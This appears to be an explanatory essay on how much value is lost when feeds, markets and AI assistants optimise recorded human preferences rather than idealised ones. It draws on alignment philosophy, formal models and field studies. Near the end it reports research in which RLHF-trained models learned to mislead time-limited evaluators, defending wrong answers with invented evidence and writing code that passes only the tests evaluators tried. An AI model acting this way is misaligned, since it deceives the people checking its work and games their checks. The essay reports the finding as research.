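# How much value is lost when systems optimise actual human preferences instead of idealised value

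## What is compared and how the loss is counted

Markets, recommendation feeds and AI assistants all work from some record of what people want, such as purchases, clicks, ratings or typed instructions. Even if these systems give people what the record shows, the result may be worse than it could have been. The loss is the difference in value between the resulting world and the best world people could have reached. Value may be judged by what people would want after careful thought, or by what is good whether or not anyone wants it. Writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right aims) and on the long-run future have tried to estimate the loss, and their answers range from a modest fraction of the achievable value to nearly all of it.

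Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe a future they call common-sense utopia, in which everyone has more or less what they would ask for. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many cultures and groups. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

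This society may still be missing a great deal of value. Suppose that it runs vast numbers of digital minds and that its law treats them as software, which humans own. Even if the minds do not suffer, they may be much worse off than they could have been, and if owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, it remains wrong when they enjoy the work. The society may also be too small. If more flourishing lives make a world better, a civilisation that stays around one star forgoes most of the good it could have done, and its inhabitants do not miss the people who never existed. Both supposed flaws rest on contested moral claims. Someone who thinks that abundance and freedom are enough will consider the same future close to the best available.

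### Kinds of preference, and three standards

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, a rating or an instruction. A revealed preference is what the person's choices, such as clicks, purchases and time spent, suggest they want. An idealised preference is what the person would want after reflection, with full information and no errors of reasoning.

Stated and revealed preferences can agree and both be mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses box A, so he asks for box A and would take it if left to himself. A helper who gives him box A satisfies both his stated and revealed preferences, but Fred will be disappointed. Yudkowsky uses "decision" for Fred's actual choice and "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

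Correcting one factual mistake is a short step. In a harder case, Fred has decided to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. This is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Idealising his preference means changing what he feels as well as what he knows. Yudkowsky calls the size of such a step its distance, which depends on how hard it would be to explain the result to the present-day Fred. At a large enough distance, Fred would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible, and theories of idealisation differ on whether those wishes would still have authority for him.

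Philosophers of AI divide the possible targets of alignment more finely:

| Target | What the system does | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literal obedience, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | What the person meant | People intend misinformed or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests | Addiction and lowered expectations shape behaviour too |
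| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still have cruel or self-destructive aims |
| Interests | What is best for the person | One person's interests can conflict with another's rights |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society sees it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Each row corrects a fault in an earlier one but is further from anything an engineer can observe. For example, engineers can record a user's instructions as text, but they have no way to log the user's informed preferences.

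The loss is measured against idealised value, but writers use this phrase and similar ones for three different things. The first is one's own idealised preferences. The second is the pooled idealised preferences of many people. Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", in so far as those wishes agree. A strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The third is what is objectively good, which might differ from what anyone would want after any amount of reflection.

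The size of the loss depends on the standard used to judge it. *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) considers a future in which people bargain successfully over humanity's long-term interests. Christiano expected this future to be worse, by his own values, than one run on those values, perhaps by a factor of ten, which would mean losing nine-tenths of the value. He called this difference modest. Someone who agreed with him on every fact about that future but judged it by humanity's pooled preferences might find no loss at all, provided that the bargainers had reflected before they bargained.

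### Two losses

Measurement loss is the value lost when a system optimises a poor measure of what people prefer. Preference loss is separate, and can occur even when a system measures people's preferences perfectly and satisfies them, because the preferences themselves may fall short of idealised value.

Suppose a video feed ranks clips by clicks, and its users click on quarrels they would rather not see. This is measurement loss, because the operator could learn what users prefer by asking them. If the operator instead found out exactly what users want from an evening and supplied it, any remaining gap between that evening and the one they would want on reflection would be preference loss. Better data about their present wants would not close that gap. The border between the two kinds of loss depends on what one counts as the preference. An analyst who takes clicks to be what people really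 want will find no measurement loss in the click-ranked feed and will have to count the whole shortfall as preference loss.

*Why might the future be good?* describes a nearly pure case of preference loss. Christiano contrasts two stories about a good future. In one, self-interested people bargain with each other and so build a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruistic people use their influence to make the world good. The self-interested people may get everything they bargain for, but Christiano sees little in self-interest that would lead them to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure that each new generation has the traits it needs for a happy life. The result might be a world of minds that crave survival, experience no joy, and have no self-interested motive to change. A survey of their preferences would not detect the loss. Christiano's conclusion rests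 on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, so a critic who gives no weight to extra people would reject part of it.

The two losses also require different evidence. Researchers can quantify measurement loss by comparing what a feed or chatbot optimises with what its users report wanting. Estimating preference loss over the long-run future requires moral argument and guesses about what later people will want. Results from present-day products provide little evidence about this loss.

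### The scale

Measuring a share of value requires a scale with a zero, a one and a rule for everything in between. Moorhouse and MacAskill set 0 at extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They set 1 at the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, on a well-informed probability distribution over futures. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great" and one worth more than 0.9 near-best, or a "eutopia".

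Gambles determine the values between extinction (0) and the best feasible future (1). A future F is worth p if getting F for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, because that gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If F is worth 0.4, for example, a fair coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than F, because the toss is worth 0.5. Futures worse than extinction get negative values by the same method. A future is worth −1 if an even gamble between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

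Many people would recoil from staking common-sense utopia on that coin toss. If they also judge the guaranteed utopia to be the better prospect, they value it above 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the claim that most attractive futures fall far short, but concede that it is not intuitively obvious given this definition of value.

The two losses multiply on this scale. If, to use invented figures, fully satisfying people's actual preferences would lead to a world worth 0.4, and a flawed proxy (the measurable objective a system optimises in place of what people really want) delivers half of that, the outcome is worth 0.2. A perfect proxy would raise it only to 0.4. This calculation works only if the half is measured in idealised value. A product team that doubles its users' reported satisfaction may increase idealised value by much less, or reduce it.

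The value assigned to a given future also depends on the moral view. In an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on two views that put a ceiling on how good things can get, and 0.0001 on a view without one. The evenly weighted average is about 0.53. They consider this average arbitrary because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. It also has an absurd consequence. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had believed, and someone averaging this way would have responded by cutting the weight of the no-ceiling view to less than a billionth of what it had been. The scale works well for shares within one moral view but poorly for comparisons between views.

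Some moral views do not fit on it at all. The construction borrows the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set for representing preferences over gambles by numbers:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. Someone who holds that a contemplative civilisation and an adventurous one are simply incomparable rejects this.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.
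- Continuity: for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Anyone who thinks that no chance of a good future, however high, could justify the slightest risk of some atrocity rejects this.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third outcome does not reverse their order. People who give extra weight to worst cases, beyond their probability, often violate it.

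Someone can meet the conditions without being a consequentialist, because a person can rank every outcome and still hold that it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best one. The conditions also don't specify any numbers. As Joe Carlsmith points out in *On expected utility*, they require choices to be consistent, but people still decide for themselves what is worth a given risk.

The scale also requires that the best feasible future be better than extinction. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* considers extinction under a range of population theories, and some of them do not meet this requirement. For a strict negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, no future can be better than an empty one, so there is no distance between 0 and 1 from which to calculate a share. Some versions of the procreation asymmetry, the claim that the happiness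 of a possible life gives no reason to create it, lead to a similar difficulty.

A future with a low score can still be very good, as Moorhouse pointed out in April 2026 when he answered readers in the discussion thread of Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026), an online forum event. A world that captures a tiny share of the best feasible value could contain real joy, freedom and discovery, and far more good than humanity has achieved so far. Its share is tiny because the best feasible future would be so much better. But the low score does affect how gambles compare. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future, then a one-in-5,000 chance of that best future, with extinction otherwise, is twice as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. People who find that incredible have a reason to doubt the moral view that produced the figure.

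### Where the question came from

In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what task to give a very powerful AI, and warned against building one that attends to a person's decision but ignores the person's volition. His 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in reliable detail, a thesis now called value fragility. Christiano was more hopeful in 2013. He expected natural selection to favour patience, so that people who care about the distant future would gain the most influence over it, and he thought their values would be largely altruistic. A later reply, *Should we expect the future to be good*, breaks his argument into three premises, disputes it, and concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good.

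The research organisation Forethought gave the question its current form in August 2025. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes avoiding near-worthless futures from improving the futures in which humanity survives. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* multiplies the chance of surviving by the value of the future given survival. If, again with invented figures, the chance is 0.9 and the value is 0.2, the product is 0.18. Halving the risk of not surviving would add 0.01 to the product, while raising the value from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.09.

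That arithmetic matters only if a value such as 0.3 is achievable. If almost every possible future were either near-best or near-worthless, there would be few intermediate futures to aim for. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this dichotomy, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources, with only some of those resources going to excellent uses.

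## How recorded preferences differ from what people would want on reflection

Suppose Maria, a nurse, opens a video app after a late shift. If she had all the facts and thought it over, she would want twenty minutes of comedy and then a full night's sleep. The app's software instead maximises a number that engineers compute from logs of what Maria and millions of other people did. Information about her preference can be lost when she makes a choice, when the app logs that choice, and when engineers turn the logs into an objective.

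What Maria wants at this moment may already fall short of what she would want on reflection, a gap called preference loss. She may not know how badly a short night will affect her, just as Fred lacked information when he guessed the wrong box. She may also have adapted her wants to her circumstances. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, draws on the economist Amartya Sen to argue that people do this when their circumstances are constrained, so a nurse who has never had free evenings may stop wanting them. And Maria may never have settled how rest ranks against amusement. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, some of which can't be measured in a common unit, so there may be no finished ranking to discover.

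The later stages add measurement loss. Maria means to stop after five clips but watches forty. Li notes that circumstances can also push people into choices that do not match what they care about. Uncertainty makes people inconsistent too. In two experiments Li cites, about half of the participants made choices that were inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. The log records the forty clips but not Maria's intention to stop, her reasons for watching, or the clips she would have picked if the app had offered them.

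To turn the log into an objective, engineers need a rule that connects choices to wants. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U is how much the person values the result and β measures how reliably they choose. At β = 0 people choose at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the option they value most. The rule treats errors as random, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that human errors are systematic. If Maria stays up past her bedtime every night watching videos, software built on this rule will treat that as a strong liking for late videos. The rule also requires a single number for every option, even if Maria's values don't fit on one scale.

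### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) isolate the effect of weak self-control. They assume a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Such a platform is like a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

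In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user consumes items one after another and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item and wants another with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". When it wants another, the user continues without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to continue, based on what it expects from the rest of the session. The deliberate self gains v per item on average until it loses interest, and nothing after that. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. They count only the deliberate self's gains as the user's utility.

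A session therefore has two phases. The deliberate self's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W. The impulsive self then holds the user for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. Adding the phases gives:

- expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first quantity would be negative, the deliberate self does not open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

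The table works through the equations with invented figures, starting from v = 1.8, q = 0.8 and W = 1.

| Content | Moreishness p | Session length (items) | Deliberate self's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Better content (v and q both up by 1/30) | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| More moreish content | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Still more moreish | 0.75 | 8 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.8 | 9 | 0 |
| Past the limit | above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

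Two changes each lengthen the session from five items to six, but one raises the user's utility from 4 to 5 and the other lowers it from 4 to 3. A platform that records only session length cannot tell them apart. If the platform keeps adding moreishness because sessions keep getting longer, it will stop at nine items, where the user gains nothing over staying away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the user ends up with no gain whatever the starting values, as long as only moreishness varies. If the platform went one step further, the user would quit, which is how the model explains heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

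Engagement can be a good proxy for utility. In the second row, where only quality improves, maximising engagement also maximises utility. The two qualities often occur together, because people may be glad to have seen content that grips them. Suppose each rise in p also raises v by 0.8 times as much. As engagement increases, utility first rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at six items, then falls to zero at about twelve and a half items, where engagement is highest. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once it is optimised.

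The model's floor of zero depends on the deliberate self forecasting each visit correctly and being able to stay away. A user who underestimates the app's pull could end up worse off than if the app did not exist. The model also measures value by the deliberate self's preferences alone. This is a stipulation, and someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment has some value of its own would calculate a smaller loss from the same sessions. The equations show how a loss can arise even when the operator means well, but measuring its size requires field data from platforms.

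### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want

Even a complete record of Maria's behaviour would not be enough to work out which self was in charge. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that no amount of behavioural data is enough for this. The paper describes a person using a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number, from −1 to 1, to every action in every situation. The planner represents how well or badly the person pursues those wants, and turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

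At eleven at night, Maria can either watch another clip or go to sleep, and she watches. Her choice fits two opposite accounts of what she wants. In the first, her reward function R gives 1 to watching and −1 to sleeping, and her planner is rational, so she takes the action with the highest reward. In the second, her reward function is −R, which gives −1 to watching and 1 to sleeping, and her planner is anti-rational, so she always takes the action with the lowest reward. A helper who switched off her phone would harm her if the first account were true, but help her if the second were.

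Observing Maria for longer would not show which of the two accounts is right. Reversing the rewards and reversing the planner cancel out in every situation, so both accounts make the same predictions about everything she will ever do. On a third account, Maria wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless of reward. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Caution would not solve the problem for an AI system that tried to serve Maria without making assumptions about her planner. Whatever the system did, some reward function would make its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) at least half of the worst possible.

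Scientists usually choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data, but Mindermann and Armstrong show that this fails too. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The programs for the first and second Marias differ by only a couple of minus signs, so they are about equally long. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest of all. "Maria wants precisely whatever she does, and plans perfectly" adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. A believable account has to specify in detail how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. In one well-known experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about minus signs is a theorem, given a reasonable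 programming language, but the claim that believable accounts are long is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with qualitative arguments.

The analyst therefore has to add normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as planning well. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, so the theorem does not make preferences unknowable. Nobody seriously believes in the anti-rational Maria, but in practice the analyst also needs an assumption to choose between two believable Marias, one who enjoys forty clips and one who cannot stop. Asking her helps only if the analyst assumes that her answer reflects what she wants, because answering a question is also behaviour.

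### What pooling many people's comparisons adds

The recorded preferences discussed so far came from one person, but chatbot developers pool the judgements of many. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer fits a single scoring function to all the comparisons, then trains the chatbot further to give answers that score highly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how well the resulting chatbot serves the people who supplied the comparisons. They observe that the scoring function describes a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices at once, and who may not resemble any real person.

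In their model each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible answer and compares answers with some noise. A user prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), which is Boltzmann rationality for two options. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. When each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

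(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited users. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get 40 per cent of the average utility they could have had. For β = 10 it is about 5, and they get 20 per cent.

Suppose a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.2 and that of any other answer is 0.08, so A is two and a half times as good. If β is 5, the minority choose A over any given rival about 99 per cent of the time, and the majority do so about 38 per cent of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and a tiny change in the group sizes would make it exactly half. The rivals also tie with one another. Value is lost because a developer who sees only these comparisons cannot tell that A is the best answer.

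The comparisons carry some information about how strongly people feel, because users choose more consistently when they care more. But this consistency levels off as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference for A is ten times as strong as the majority's preference against it, yet it moves choice probabilities only about four times as far from 50%. The effect is larger when people choose more reliably, so the bound rises with β. As β approaches zero, the bound approaches 1, because very noisy choices, if there are enough of them, reflect intensity almost proportionally.

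Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF is at least about β when β is large, roughly double the unavoidable minimum. In practice developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. This can happen because RLHF fits its scores best to the pairs that come up most often, while the constraint may restrict the model to two answers that people rarely compared directly. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the model so that its answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other model equally close to the original. Its distortion never exceeds the formula above, with or without the constraint.

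These are worst cases over hypothetical populations, so they do not estimate how much value today's chatbots lose. They also assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's. They measure loss against the average of people's actual utilities, mistakes included, so they leave out any further loss from the gap between those utilities and what the same people would want on reflection.

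### Testing choices against second thoughts

Laboratory experiments can check whether people stand by their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with six rules from decision theory, including transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (if you choose A from a set of three, you also choose A when one of the other two is missing). Participants first said which rules they wanted to follow, and a rule they selected could be used to make a paid choice on their behalf. They then chose among lotteries that the experimenters had designed to tempt them into breaking the rules, with prizes of up to $30. Finally, the experimenters showed them where their choices broke rules they had selected, and let them change the lottery choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

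Participants selected the rules about 85 per cent of the time. They selected reversed versions, such as a rule that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A, only about 10 per cent of the time, so they were not simply accepting every rule they were offered. Yet those who selected a rule broke it about as often as those who did not. When participants saw that a lottery choice broke a rule they had selected, they changed the choice in 47 per cent of cases, renounced the rule in 13 per cent, and kept both in just over a third.

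On that evidence, nearly half of the conflicting choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reproduced the original results from the original data, but found that people were reliably more willing to revise a choice to follow a genuine rule than a reversed one for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A new online experiment with 451 participants tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives and found the same pattern as the original study, with smaller effects.

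Bayle and colleagues suspect that the other four rules are harder to apply, so people fail to see the violation even when someone points it out. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) suggests that people may instead break a rule on purpose and regard that as rational. If people cannot see the conflict, their choices still differ from what they would want on reflection, but if they reject the rule, there may be nothing to correct.

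In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) found a similar pattern to the original experiment with larger, though imagined, stakes. They asked 596 Cornell students about retirement investments, showed them where their choices clashed with standard rules, and let them reconsider. The reconsidered choices were on average more consistent with almost all of the rules. However, consistency is only part of idealisation, because a person can make all their choices coherent and still be misinformed about what retirement is like.

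Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked survey respondents which of two imaginary options they would choose and which they thought would give them greater wellbeing. In one scenario, a job paying $80,000 a year leaves time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while an otherwise similar job pays $140,000 but has unusual hours. The two answers usually matched but sometimes differed in systematic ways. Respondents' expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices, even after the analysis accounted for predicted wellbeing.

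A gap between what people choose and what would make them happiest is not necessarily a loss. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that people who choose a less happy option are not making a mistake, and that scientists have misread what they want. A parent who takes a better-paid job for the sake of the children may knowingly give up some happiness and still endorse the decision however long they reflect on it. In that case, a system that steered the parent towards the happier option would move further from what the parent would want on reflection.

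A helper can sometimes reduce people's mistakes in choosing, even if its preferences differ from theirs. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that shortlists options for a fallible person to choose from. Suppose that Alice's best route is the first of three, but one time in ten she mistakes the second for the best. A map app that shared her ranking would offer her the first and second routes, so she could still make this mistake. If an app with a different ranking offered her the first and third instead, she would always pick the best one.

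Song and colleagues prove a narrower result than the title might suggest. The person does better if the algorithm swaps two of the items they value least, because poor alternatives are easier to reject, but worse if it demotes their most valued item below a lesser one. In other cases, the effect depends on how accurate the person is and how far apart the items are. The benefit therefore comes from an algorithm that agrees with the person about what matters most and leaves the final choice to them. But if 99 per cent of users share one ranking and 1 per cent have a very different one, the algorithm with the highest total welfare serves the majority and can leave the minority worse off than if they had chosen alone.

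### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise four assumptions that they call preferentist: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents ought to do so, that aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their aggregate preferences. In their view, measuring preferences better would not fix these assumptions.

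One objection to relying on recorded preferences is that some values resist a single ranking. Someone torn between caring for a parent and taking a post abroad may find neither option better. If the options were equally good, a small pay rise would settle the choice, but often it would not. A survey that forces a choice will still record a ranking. Recorded preferences also leave out reasons. Two people may pick the same chatbot answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is flattering, and the comparison data will be identical. Preferences also change over time and conflict between contexts, so it is unclear which of them a system should satisfy. Expected utility theory describes how agents should pursue their preferences but does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

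Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with norms that suit its social role. A general-purpose assistant would aim to do what a good assistant does, and the people it affects would negotiate what that involves. Different systems would follow different norms. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may put more weight on holistic care and advocacy for the patient, and physicians on accurate diagnosis, while both professions accept principles such as autonomy and justice. Pooling their preferences would obscure this difference, which is useful because nurses and physicians have different roles.

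A critic can object that preferences will still shape the negotiation because people will argue for the norms they like, but people can also endorse norms that go against their own preferences. A nurse might like to read a colleague's medical file and still judge that a hospital's assistant should refuse to show it. The harder problem is who gets to negotiate. Li warns that such processes depend on a society's capacity to run them and could worsen existing inequalities. These norms are also meant more to limit harm than to achieve the best outcome, so an assistant that follows them might leave much achievable value unrealised. If some values are incommensurable, part of the gap between recorded and idealised preferences has no definite size.

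The best case for sticking with preferences rests on autonomy and on distrust of anyone who would override them. Maria is entitled to watch forty clips even if she would be better off asleep, and overriding her does some harm even when the person who does it is right about her interests. Often that person will be wrong. Anyone who corrects other people's choices needs a theory of their errors, and the theorem about planners and rewards shows that the data alone cannot supply one. Mindermann and Armstrong collect evidence that these theories are unstable. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, and the order of survey questions can change what people report about their own values. In the laboratory, a planner who treated every broken rule as an error would have overruled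 people on four rules out of six without good evidence that they would agree.

Autonomy is a better reason to respect some recorded preferences than others. It is a strong reason to respect a bedtime limit that Maria sets for herself in the afternoon, but a much weaker reason to respect her fortieth click, on a clip that the platform selected because it would keep her watching. Distrust of theories about what people really want applies to the company too, because if it takes the click as proof of what Maria wants, it is relying on a theory of her mind that the data cannot confirm.

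## Measured losses in social media feeds and chatbots

Maria's clicks don't show whether she enjoyed her fortieth clip or just failed to stop, but researchers can question people like her under better conditions. They can ask her when she is not scrolling which posts she wants to see, tell her how a purchase turned out before she rates the chatbot that advised her, or have her stay off an app for six weeks and then ask how she feels. Her answer will still fall short of what she would want with full information, but it is more considered than a click, so the gap between her answer and her behaviour is a rough measure of how much value the system loses.

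### Ranking by engagement

In early 2023 Twitter (now X) ordered its main feed by predicting whether a user would engage with each tweet, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted the tweets this ranking picked. The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks that February. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

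Overall, participants rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD lower than the recent political ones. The ranking's tweets expressed much more anger (0.47 SD), and its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 SD each). Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) but also a little happier (0.12 SD).

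Twitter's internal experiments found that people spend more time on the site with its engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, so the extra time came with almost no gain in what users said they wanted, and with a loss for political tweets. Critics of engagement ranking often describe worse results than these. But a chronological feed is an easy baseline to beat because it doesn't try to guess which tweets a person would value, so a narrow improvement over it is weak evidence about how much value a better ranking could add.

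In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Some readers might endorse that feed after thinking it over, but others might be dismayed at how one-sided it was, so stated preferences can fall short of idealised ones too. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility sharply without making the feed more one-sided. A platform has far more than twenty tweets to choose from, and might find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome.

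The audit covers one moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranking had already influenced whom they followed, so it also affected their chronological feed. Evidence of lasting harm is harder to find. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which detected no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation over up to three months. Those experiments could not detect whether people gradually learn to write whatever the ranking rewards.

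### What happens when people leave

If a feed makes its users' lives much worse, quitting should help them noticeably. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomised experiments run before the 2020 US election. Some people deactivated their account for six weeks, while a control group did so for only the first week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) relative to the controls, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.041 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.06 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

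The effects are small, but on average people feel very slightly better without an app they choose to open every day. The average may hide bigger differences between people. In exploratory analyses, users over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. The comparison also excludes any lasting benefit of the first week off, because the control group took that week off too. People also use social media for reasons other than mood, and someone might accept being slightly more anxious in exchange for news of their friends.

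Another kind of experiment tests whether people want to cut their own use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people limit their future screen time, and those people used their phones substantially less. From this and other evidence, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. This is the closest field evidence for the split between an impulsive and a deliberate self that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled. The share of value lost may differ from 31 per cent, because the minutes people would cut are probably the ones they value least, and because the loss depends on what they would have done instead.

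Quitting a platform alone is also different from everyone quitting. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn and co-authors, reports paid experiments with college students about TikTok and Instagram. The platforms looked valuable by the usual measure, which is the payment a student would demand to give up the app while everyone else kept it. But the platform itself makes it unpleasant to be the only one without the app. When the researchers took this into account, the estimated benefit became negative, and some active users would have paid for the product not to exist. Their daily use showed that they preferred to be on the app while their friends were there, but it could not show that they would rather nobody used it.

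### Approval from people who cannot check

Chatbot developers optimise approval more directly than feed operators do, since training can reward a model for each answer that people like. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the consequences. The researchers trained two small models with RLHF or a close imitation of it, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared these verdicts with more reliable evidence: answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and a full set of tests for the programs.

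Training the models raised evaluators' approval rate for their output by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the output more accurate. Evaluators also got worse at catching mistakes. In one question-answering setup, they accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65 per cent after. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to try.

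These models are well out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment's comparison is useful. The evaluators wanted to find the right answer, and the researchers paid them more when they did. The loss therefore came from the conditions in which they judged, and more time would have recovered some of it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave people better information instead of more time. They trained one version of a shopping assistant on ratings given at the end of each conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television the customer bought had the features they needed. Another language model played the customers during training, but 200 people then tested the finished assistants across ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had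 to ask the assistant which products met it. Participants rated the assistant before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
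| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

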